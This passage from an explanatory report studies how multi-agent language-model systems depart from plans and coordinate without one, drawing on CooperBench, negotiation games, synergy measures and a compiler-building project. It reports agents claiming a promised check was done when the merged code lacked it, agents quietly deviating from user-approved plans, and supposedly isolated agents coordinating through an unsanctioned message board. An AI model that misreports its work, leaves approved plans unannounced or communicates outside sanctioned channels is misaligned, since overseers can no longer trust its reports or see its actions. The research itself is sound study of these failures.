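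The label also covers agents that break a company policy or a direct instruction, so fewer than 41 runs failed because an agent left a written plan. But it excludes cases where the plan was wrong. Barke and colleagues use "intent–plan misalignment" for failures in which an agent misreads what the user wanted and then carries out a bad plan perfectly. This was the critical failure in 9.1% of the Magentic-One runs. Safety policies or access restrictions blocked the agents in another 20.5%, and our procedure would class these failures as inability.

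The annotators found 295 failures of all kinds in the 44 Magentic-One runs, nearly seven per run, but the table counts only one from each. It leaves out cases where an agent left the plan and then recovered.

### What users complain about

Departures also annoy the people who approved the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. Of these, 763 (11.5%) were "execution deviation", where the agent left an expected course of action, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. In another 863 (13.0%), the agent violated explicit instructions. One user's complaint, as paraphrased in the paper, was "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

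Only 35 reports (0.5%) described the opposite fault, in which an agent kept following a plan after events had made it out of date. Users may rarely see this happen, or they may blame the plan when it does.

The 11.5% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents leave an approved plan. People choose what to post, and Mittal and colleagues expect them to favour unusual or frustrating experiences. Coding communities were among the largest and most active. The researchers excluded posts about things an agent couldn't do, which removed many cases of inability. Their classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found in a test sample, because they set it to avoid false alarms.

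In a survey used to check the complaints, 73 experienced users read short scenarios and said whether each kind of failure had happened to them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had practically no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it (0.03). The users also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, so a quiet substitution may well go unreported.

Complaints about poor adherence of any kind fell from 31% to 21% of all complaints over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but complaints about wasted resources and endless runs grew over the same period, which alone would lower the share for adherence. Most of this evidence also concerns a person directing an agent rather than an orchestrator directing workers.

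### Two programmers without an orchestrator

Agents can also depart from plans they made with each other. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. It worked on its own copy of the code and couldn't see its partner's copy or feature description. The two agents could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and tested both features.

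The researchers had written a combined solution for every set of features, so a workable plan always existed. In 77% of the tasks, the individual solutions they had written conflicted with each other, so the agents had good reason to coordinate.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both features itself. Averaged over all five models tested, working in pairs lowered success by 30%. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. All five models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

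In a test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been easier than average. If each extra agent also added a feature that had to pass its tests, some of the decline would have occurred even with perfect coordination.

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. When the agents could send messages, they spent up to 20% of their steps on them. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts (edits that the software can't combine) for four of the five models but had no significant effect on any model's success.

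The paper's explanation is that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to build. In one run, two agents carefully divided the lines of a file but never discussed what values their code should use, and the merged program failed. In the bicycle team, A and B could divide the research without overlap and still produce findings that don't fit together, because A priced one class of electric bicycle and B looked up the law for another.

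Pairs of agents whose first message contained a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs without one. The difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels. But the agents decided whether to open with a plan, and those that did may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planning.

### Broken promises and successful divisions of work

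To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and gave each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent heard exactly what its partner would add, then worked as if that code wouldn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised a check at certain lines and reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

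Broken commitments therefore account for 16 of 50 runs (32%, with an interval of about 21% to 46%). The example in the table looks like an unreported substitution or omission, since the agent claimed to have finished, but it may instead have written the check and lost it in a later edit or before the merge. The category also includes pairs of agents that never set up an agreement they could verify.

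The partner in that example couldn't check the claim because it couldn't see the other copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest having agents paste the relevant code into their messages or test the combined program before declaring it finished. They also suspect, though the benchmark doesn't test this, that training makes models less likely to rely on claims they can't verify, which would help explain why so many agents worked as if their partner's code didn't exist.

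Some pairs did divide the work well, although nothing in their prompts told them how. They did it in three ways:

- They agreed who would do which part, and both agents confirmed it.
- They split a file into exact line ranges, so that their edits couldn't collide.
- One agent offered complete alternative plans that specified what each of them would do, and the other picked one.

Khatua and colleagues call these patterns rare and largely absent from the failed runs, but give no rate. They identified the patterns by reading successful runs, so we can't tell how much the agreements contributed to success. Each agreement is also a written plan, even though no orchestrator wrote it, so we can score adherence to it as we would for any other plan. Coordination that the agents never put into words needs different statistical tests.

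### Agreeing on a plan and carrying it out

A pair of agents can fail because it never agreed on a good plan or because one agent later abandoned the plan. *When Plans Collide*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separates these failures in a negotiation game. It divides joint planning into three stages: learning what the partner needs, committing to a shared plan, and acting on that plan. The pairs had problems at every stage. They disclosed too little, stuck to early proposals made without enough information, and sometimes agreed on a plan in words and then abandoned it.

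*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes what seems to be the same game in more detail. Two agents share a limited stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that earn points, for example 50 points for three units of wood and two of stone. Each agent can send the other up to five messages, and then both buy resources at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the stock, neither gets any points. A game has four rounds.

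The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone when given all the information, so they knew in advance that a good plan was feasible and that the models could find one. The table shows how often pairs running on the same model reached the best joint result.

| Agents' goals | Without messages | With messages |
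|---|---|---|
| In strong conflict | 7.5% | 33.0% |
| Fully compatible | 39.7% | 70.2% |

Messages helped a great deal in this game but didn't improve success in *CooperBench*. This may be because most of the difficulty in the game lies in deciding who takes what. That is similar to deciding who edits which lines of a file, which messages also helped with in *CooperBench*.

Even with compatible goals, the pairs missed the best result in about 30% of rounds. This figure doesn't measure how often an agent broke an agreement. If both agents try to buy six units of wood from a stock of ten, they may never have agreed on a division, they may have agreed on one that totals more than ten, or one of them may have broken a sound agreement. To separate these cases, we have to compare each purchase with the last division that both agents accepted.

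The agents also write notes that their partner can't see. If an agent's notes record the agreed four units as six, it probably misunderstood or lost track of the agreement. If the notes record four but the agent buys six, misunderstanding is less likely. Like any written reasoning, the notes can support a classification but not prove it.

Sticking to a plan can also be a mistake. Yao and colleagues looked at rounds in which pairs of Qwen agents had compatible goals but missed the best result. The pairs repeated their previous purchases in 31 of 51 cases when both agents remembered earlier rounds, and in 5 of 24 when one agent's memory was wiped between rounds.

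In both *CooperBench* and the negotiation game, the agents are peers. Neither can assign work to the other or settle a disagreement, and each has its own feature or project to complete. Workers under an orchestrator receive a ready-made plan, so they can't fail to agree on one in the same way. They can still abandon it, but these studies don't show how often.

### Why failed runs can't give the rate of departures

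MAST's labels mostly describe failures, Barke and colleagues studied only failed runs, and Khatua and colleagues looked for causes in failed runs. Such samples can show which departures occur, but not how common they are.

Suppose the bicycle team writes 1,000 reports, of which 200 are bad, and A left the plan in 120 of the bad ones. Someone who reads only the bad reports will find departures in 60% of them. The overall rate also depends on the good reports:

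*P*(departure) = *P*(departure | bad) × *P*(bad) + *P*(departure | good) × *P*(good)

A left the plan in 60% of the 200 bad reports, but whether departures are associated with bad reports also depends on how often A left the plan in the 800 good ones. If A did so in 5% of the good reports, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 16%. If A did so in 60% of them, the overall rate is also 60%, and departures have no association with bad reports.

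In Barke and colleagues' τ-bench runs, for example, 39 of the 115 tasks failed, 8 of them because of an adherence failure. Adherence failures therefore occurred in at least 7% of all runs. They didn't analyse the 76 successful runs, which could contain any number of harmless or helpful adherence failures.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both successful and failed runs of agents that investigate problems step by step. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps needlessly in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Someone who read only the failed runs would probably have blamed repetition for many of the failures.

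To estimate how often workers leave a plan, we should sample at random from all the team's completed runs and hide the outcomes from the labelers. A labeler who knows a report was bad will look harder for something A did wrong. Oota and colleagues' figures for plans of different lengths don't have this problem, because their verifier scored successful and failed runs alike.

### Testing whether a departure caused the failure

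Finding a departure in a failed run also doesn't show that it caused the failure. Barke and colleagues give an example from Who&When, an earlier dataset that labels the agent and step responsible for each failure. In one Magentic-One run, Who&When labels a step as responsible, but the orchestrator later recovered from it by handing the work from WebSurfer to FileSurfer. The run became unrecoverable only afterwards, when an agent invented a file path.

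Even the improved definition depends on how a single run happened to end. The agents didn't recover from the invented path in this run, but they might recover in four out of ten attempts.

An automatic check can also assign blame wrongly. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes software that compares each message between agents with fixed rules and can stop the run if a message breaks one. In the first version of the paper, Elina counted every early stop in three of the six workflows as a prevented error. A later review of all 94 stops found that 35 were false alarms. When Elina counted those as failed work, the agents did worse with the software than without it in four of the six workflows.

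To test whether A's switch to the comparison site ruined the report, we can use selective replay, described earlier, to restart the team just before the switch. In half of the new runs we make A open a shop's site, and in the other half we make it open the comparison site again. Then

Effect of the step = *P*(good report | step corrected) − *P*(good report | step repeated)

If the team writes a good report in 70% of the corrected runs and 20% of the uncorrected ones, the departure caused most of the failures. If the figures are 70% and 65%, the original failure was mostly bad luck. Without the uncorrected runs, we would see 70% in both cases and credit the correction. By the same formula as before, detecting the 5-point difference would take nearly 1,400 runs per group.

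The correction must change only the step we are blaming. If we give A a finished list of shop prices, we also remove every later chance for A to make a mistake. In the extreme case, we could "correct" C's last step by giving C a perfect report, and that step would seem responsible for every failure.

Cemri and colleagues tested changes to the design of a whole system, ChatDev, in which the agent playing the chief product officer could end a discussion without the chief executive's consent. When they gave the chief executive the final say, success rose by 9.4%. Adding a check of the program against the task's goals raised it by 15.6%. If both figures are percentage points on their set of 30 programming problems, the changes solved about three and five more problems, respectively. These reruns are evidence that the design matters, but they don't identify the step that caused any particular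 failure.

Two steps can also each have a large effect on the same failure. Suppose A took an outdated price from the comparison site, and C had been told to check every price against the shop's site but didn't. Correcting either step would fix most of the reports, so each could have an effect of 50 points or more. The effects therefore don't have to add up to 100, and a procedure that must pick only one step will leave out a fault the firm could also have fixed.

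## Finding coordination that the plan does not describe

Agents can also coordinate in ways that the plan does not mention. Suppose worker A looks up prices only for electric bicycles with motors of up to 250 watts, and worker B researches only the law for that class. Their findings cover the same class of bicycle, even though the plan and both delegation messages mention only "electric bicycles".

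B may have opened A's notes in a shared folder and followed them. This would be unplanned coordination, where agents adjust to each other in ways no written plan specifies. But 250 watts is also a common legal limit in Europe, and A and B may run on the same model. Each could have chosen the 250-watt class independently, much as single programming agents keep to a default workflow when they have no plan. Their findings would match either way. If A moved on to more powerful bicycles, though, B would follow only if it was responding to A.

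### How agents can coordinate without a plan

| Route | How it could work in the bicycle team | How to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training and prompts | A and B both take "electric bicycle" to mean up to 250 watts | run them on different models, with differently worded prompts |
| Common feedback | the orchestrator tells both workers that the findings are too long, and each cuts its own part | give each worker feedback saved from another run |
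| Messages between workers | A tells B which class it is pricing | withhold the messages, or swap in messages from another run |
| Traces in shared files | B opens A's half-finished price list | give each worker its own folder |

Shared training can make the agents' work match without any contact between them, so by itself it isn't coordination in our sense. It is hard to block completely, because different models learn from much of the same text. The other routes let one agent's behaviour affect another's. With common feedback, this can happen even if neither agent knows the other exists. For example, if A writes too much, B also receives the complaint and shortens its own work.

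Builders may not know about every route agents can use to coordinate. In *CooperBench*, some pairs of agents divided up files by message although no prompt told them how, but the researchers had provided the message channel. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. The list of routes should therefore be based on what the agents can actually reach as well as on the system's design.

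### Testing whether the agents respond to each other

The plan already explains some of the coordination between workers. If step 3 is for C to use A's findings, C's draft will depend on A's list. To remove what the plan predicts, we first work out what each worker usually does across many runs with the same task, plan and delegation messages, then look only at how each run differs from that. If A usually lists ten shops but lists fourteen in one run, its deviation is +4.

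Next, we check whether the workers' deviations go together. For a yes-or-no choice, such as keeping to 250 watts, we can calculate

Dependence = *P*(A and B both do it) − *P*(A does it) × *P*(B does it)

Suppose two workers each keep to 250 watts in 90% of runs, and both do so in 81%. They agree very often, but the dependence is zero because independent choices would also coincide in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs. Two workers with the same habit and no contact would produce this result. If each worker kept to 250 watts in 50% of runs and both did so in 45%, the dependence would be 45 − 25 = 20 percentage points, and a shared habit alone couldn't explain it.

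We can make the same comparison by building mock teams from the logs, with worker A from one run and worker B from another. The workers in a mock team had the same training, task and instructions, but they could not respond to each other. If their findings fit together as well as those of the real teams, similar habits are enough to explain the fit in the real teams.

A mock team should combine only runs of the same task. Suppose half of the firm's jobs concern Europe, where both workers always keep to 250 watts, and half concern the United States, where neither does. Across all runs, each worker keeps to 250 watts half the time, and both do so in the same run half the time. If the workers were independent, both would do so only 25% of the time, so the measured dependence is 25 points, even though the workers are only responding to the job.

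An event during a run, such as a website outage, can also affect both workers. So the last step is to block one route at a time and run the team again. If the dependence falls from 20 points to zero when each worker has its own folder, the dependence came through the shared folder. If two routes carry the same information, blocking either one may change nothing, so we also need runs with both blocked.

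Changing what one agent does gives the clearest answer. A script can put a note from A in the shared folder, which in half of the runs names bicycles of up to 250 watts and in the other half names more powerful ones. Then

Response of B = *P*(B covers powerful bicycles | the note names them) − *P*(B covers powerful bicycles | the note names the other class)

B's model, prompt and task are the same in both halves, so shared habits can't cause a difference between them. A response of 60 points means B is adjusting to A's notes, while a response close to zero means B isn't using them, even if the findings fit together well in ordinary runs.

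Running each agent alone is a simpler control, but it can exaggerate the role of interaction. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) looked for behaviours such as leading and agreeing in groups of agents that had no assigned roles. These behaviours appeared in 64.3% of messages in the groups and in 4.2% when the same agents ran alone. The paper concludes that the agents' different roles came from interaction. But an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with, so most of these behaviours would disappear in the solo runs even if each agent brought a fixed character to every group. Placing each agent in a saved conversation from another group would be a fairer test.

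### Synergy

Comparing agents two at a time can miss some kinds of joint behaviour. Suppose a firm needs prices for both the bicycles it sells online and those it sells in shops, and agents A and B each choose at random which of the two groups to price.

| A's choice | B's choice | Is the price list complete? |
|---|---|---|
| online | online | no |
| online | shops | yes |
| shops | online | yes |
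| shops | shops | no |

This is the exclusive-or rule, because the list is complete only if exactly one of the two workers chose shops. If we know only one worker's choice, the chance of a complete list is still 50%, but if we know both, we know the result.

We can measure this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

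*H* is the entropy we used earlier for the orchestrator's choice of worker. Here, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit because the list is equally likely to be complete or incomplete. A's choice alone or B's choice alone leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so each provides 0 bits of information. The two choices together leave no uncertainty, so they provide 1 bit. Information available only from the agents together is called synergy.

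Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two agents provide about a result into four parts:

*I*(A, B; *Y*) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

In our example, the parts are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If A and B always made the same choice, and the result depended on that choice, the redundant part would be 1 and the others 0, because knowing either agent's choice would be enough to know the result.

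The equation doesn't fix the size of each part, so researchers have to choose a rule for calculating one of them, and different rules give different results. Suppose the list is complete only if both workers choose shops. The two choices then provide 0.81 bits in total. One method that Riedl and Rosas present gives a synergy of 0.31 bits. Another common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions and gives a synergy of 0.5 bits.

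Synergy also doesn't show that agents coordinate. In our example, A and B chose at random without any contact, and the synergy was as high as it could be. If they had coordinated perfectly and always made different choices, the list would have been complete every time, so there would have been no uncertainty to explain and the synergy would have been zero. Riedl and Rosas therefore advise researchers to show that any synergy comes from interaction and not from shared cues in the experiment.

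### A guessing game without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy over time. In his game, each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't send messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents there are.

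Agents that all play the same way usually get stuck. Suppose ten agents have to make guesses that add up to 173. If they all guess 17, the total is 170, and if they all guess 18, it is 180, so they keep switching between the two. They can succeed if seven guess 17 and three guess 18, but nobody assigns these roles.

In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. A higher temperature creates random differences between agents, which can evidently help a team escape a deadlock even if no agent takes account of the others.

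The main experiment had 200 games for each of three prompts, with ten GPT-4.1 agents in every game. The plain prompt explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum engineer from Serbia who likes classical music. The third prompt included the personas and also told agents to think about what others might guess.

None of these teams had a written plan, but all three prompts included instructions to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. The third prompt added instructions to consider the other agents' roles and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". If agents in that condition complement each other, they are partly following an instruction, although it doesn't specify who should guess high or low.

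### Measures and shuffles

Riedl first subtracted each agent's equal share of the target from its guess. With a target of 173 and ten agents, the share is 17.3, so a guess of 18 becomes +0.7. This removes differences that come only from the size of the target. He then sorted the values into only two groups, high and low, because the games were too short for more.

His measures ask different questions about the next round:

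- Pairwise synergy is the information about two agents' next guesses that comes only from both of their current guesses together.
- The group score compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual agents do.
- The three-agent score is the information that three agents' current guesses provide about the group's next error.

If *V* is the group's error in one round, *V′* is its error in the next, and *X*ₖ is the adjusted guess of agent *k*, the group score is

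*S* = *I*(*V*; *V′*) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V′*)

Shared feedback can produce a positive score without any teamwork. Suppose ten agents' adjusted guesses vary independently, and every total that is too high leads to one that is too low, and vice versa. The group's error provides 1 bit about the next error. If the guesses follow a normal distribution, each agent provides only about 0.03 bits. The score is therefore about 0.7, even though no agent is adjusting to any other.

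To rule out such explanations, Riedl compared the real games with shuffled ones. One shuffle tests whether it matters who guessed what. It swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps every total the same but removes any lasting differences between agents. Another cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks. Each block in our example would still contain a high round followed by a low one, so the team would not look more coordinated than its shuffled version. Riedl also removed gradual trends and, as a stricter baseline, the behaviour of simulated agents that carry out a binary search.

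The shuffled blocks are a weaker control than mock teams. According to the paper's appendix, the method moves all ten agents' guesses together, so guesses from the same round stay side by side. If a real game scores higher than its shuffled versions, the order of events matters. That could be because the agents developed complementary roles, or because each followed the common feedback in a way that the corrections didn't remove.

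### Results by prompt

| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score higher than in shuffled games | yes (*p* < 0.001) | yes (*p* < 0.001) | yes (*p* = 0.02) |
| Games with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three-agent score above zero | no (*p* = 0.97) | no (*p* = 0.85) | yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Pairwise synergy beyond the stricter baseline, with values in three groups | no (*p* = 0.999) | no (*p* = 0.90) | yes (*p* = 0.025) |

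Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts. A larger share of persona teams than plain teams had lasting differences between agents, and the share was higher still when agents also thought about others.

Which prompt seems to produce the most coordination depends on the measure. The plain and persona teams did best on pairwise synergy, but only the teams prompted to think about others passed the stricter test. When Riedl kept the three groups of values and removed only gradual trends, the teams prompted to think about others were the only ones to fail (*p* = 0.99). He attributes this to sparse data. Given how many tests he ran, a *p*-value of 0.025 is weak evidence.

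The group score is also less convincing than its *p*-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of the games were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the games, the *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. If both figures are right, the evidence must come from small differences spread over many games, not from clear synergy in some of them.

The three-agent score gives the clearest result. The agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only when the prompt told them to think about others. Riedl found that adding a third agent to the most informative pair provided almost no further information, so these agents' information mostly overlapped. He interprets this as alignment on a common goal.

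He also tested whether synergy helps teams win. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). This analysis used only the first ten rounds, because teams that fail play longer and so have more time to develop synergy. He separately estimated that thinking about others raised success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with an interval from about 0 to 7.

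Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, differences between the conditions are good evidence of the prompts' effects. But he claims no causal direction for the synergy measures beyond the order of events in time, so they don't show that one agent's guess caused another to change its own. He also points out that the study has only one task.

### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows how often their teams reached the target.

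| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The paper reports 100 games per cell, so the margin of error for a difference in the last three rows is about 13 or 14 points. Personas therefore probably helped Gemini and Qwen3, but telling the agents to think about others didn't clearly help further and may have made Qwen3 do worse. This pattern fits the view that teams mainly need agents that differ, whether or not those agents adjust to one another. The choice of personas made no detectable difference for GPT-4.1 teams.

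The synergy results also varied by model. Qwen3 teams showed strong pairwise synergy under all three prompts. Gemini teams showed it under the plain prompt and the prompt to think about others, but not under the prompt with personas alone. Teams of the small Llama model mostly got stuck alternating between totals that were too high and too low.

Qwen3 had trouble finishing its reasoning. Its agents noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, but often didn't consider that other agents had changed their guesses in between. Some did consider this but couldn't decide what the others would do next. Riedl added an instruction for agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered more than once. This instruction may have affected the results, because an agent that keeps its guess while others change theirs helps to break the deadlock.

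Riedl and Rosas later presented the GPT-4.1 results as evidence of genuine emergence. They also warned that synergy in observed data doesn't by itself support a causal claim, and that a pattern across many agents can arise without a mechanism that involves many agents. They recommended removing or changing parts of the system to find out what produces the pattern.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared people and language models in the same kind of game. Even when the models did as well as the people, they coordinated in a fundamentally different way, so success in the game doesn't show that the agents developed the stable, complementary roles that earlier researchers found in human groups.

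### Shared conventions

Agents that meet only in pairs can also come to agree as a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 agents play a naming game. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five games, including its partners' choices, but its prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

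With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population settled on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The researchers checked for shared habits by recording what agents chose before they had any memory. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked "A", and the population always settled on it. This agreement needed no coordination, because nearly all the agents would have chosen "A" anyway. The ten-letter list in the main experiment left out "A". On that list, Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference at the start, yet their populations still agreed on a letter, which varied between runs.

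The agents responded to their partners. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents started with M 50.8% of the time. When an agent had chosen M and its partner Q, the agent switched to Q next time in 99.5% of cases. When the agent had chosen Q and its partner M, it switched to M in 95.1% of cases.

A stronger test was to add agents that always chose a different letter from the one the population had settled on. Once there were enough of them, the others switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. This is the same kind of test as the scripted note from A. The ordinary agents kept the same model and instructions, and only their partners' behaviour changed, so shared habits alone can't explain the switch.

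Shared habits still affected the outcome. Populations favoured some letters even when single agents showed no preference at the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and their results for Llama 3.1 show how it can arise. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M in 84.8% of cases, but an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q in only 45.1%. The model's preference for M therefore appeared only after certain histories. Testing a single agent with a made-up history would reveal this preference, which tests of agents without memory would miss.

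In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the conventions are spontaneous. They argue that the simulation's code makes agreement easier by reducing an agent's stock of words to the matching one after a match. They also suspect that the models learned from their training how such games turn out. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified the game as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice.

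In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the code's rule works within pairs and can't determine what the whole population agrees on. The models always answered "one opponent" when the researchers asked whether they were playing one opponent or a population. An agent that rigidly kept its first successful letter would make wider agreement harder, because different pairs start with different letters. A memorised strategy of keeping a successful convention also wouldn't explain why populations gave one up when a minority used another.

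I think the reply rebuts the idea that agents were following a known script to a known result. Barrie and Törnberg may still be right that the models learned from their training data to copy a partner after a mismatch, but an agent that copies its partner is responding to its partner, wherever it learned to do so. It is still uncertain how well agents would coordinate in an unfamiliar task, where training doesn't offer such a rule. Barrie and Törnberg propose testing this with a newly invented game.

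### Traces in shared files

Agents can coordinate through files without intending to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), which repeats and extends an earlier study, agents that didn't know anyone else existed read a partner's intermediate results from a shared store. Their instructions described the store as for their own convenience. The paper doesn't claim that they meant to coordinate.

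The size of the effect depended on the setting and partly on how the researchers built the test. One result was 28 points lower than in the earlier study. In another version of the test, most of the coordination that remained with GPT-5 nano came from "key collisions", where different agents give their entries the same name. Similar models may well choose similar names, so an agent could look for its own result and find its partner's. The partner's work still affects what the agent does, but only because the two have the same naming habits. Giving each agent's entries a random prefix would prevent these collisions while still letting agents browse the store.

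A larger project used files deliberately. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions in early 2026, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three types of processor, although it relies on an existing compiler, GCC, for one part of the process.

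The team had no orchestrator. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its work with the other agents' work and removed the file. No written plan assigned tasks to particular agents, but Carlini supplied much of the structure.

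| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| The goal and some of the compiler's design | Carlini |
| How to claim a task | Carlini's program and the version-control software |
| Which task to claim next | mostly the agents, who usually took the "next most obvious" problem |
| What counted as progress | tests that Carlini chose or wrote |
| Who removed duplicate code, improved speed, reviewed the design or wrote documentation | Carlini, who gave these jobs to particular agents |
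| What to record for later sessions | the agents, under instructions to keep progress files up to date |
| How to resolve conflicting edits | the agents |

Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he built stricter automatic checks. The quick version of the tests gave each agent a different random sample, which spread the agents' attention over the code. The progress files are harder to classify, because an agent that lists the remaining tasks has written something close to a plan for whoever reads it next.

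This is one engineer's account of one project, and no comparison team worked without the task files, but something close to a comparison happened by accident. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, the agents could easily divide the work by each picking a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was a single large task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one.

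The agents could still claim tasks through the shared folder, but this didn't help because they all faced the same problem and responded in the same way. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. The agents then hit different bugs and could work in parallel again. Much of the division of labour that no plan described had therefore come from how his tests split up the problem.
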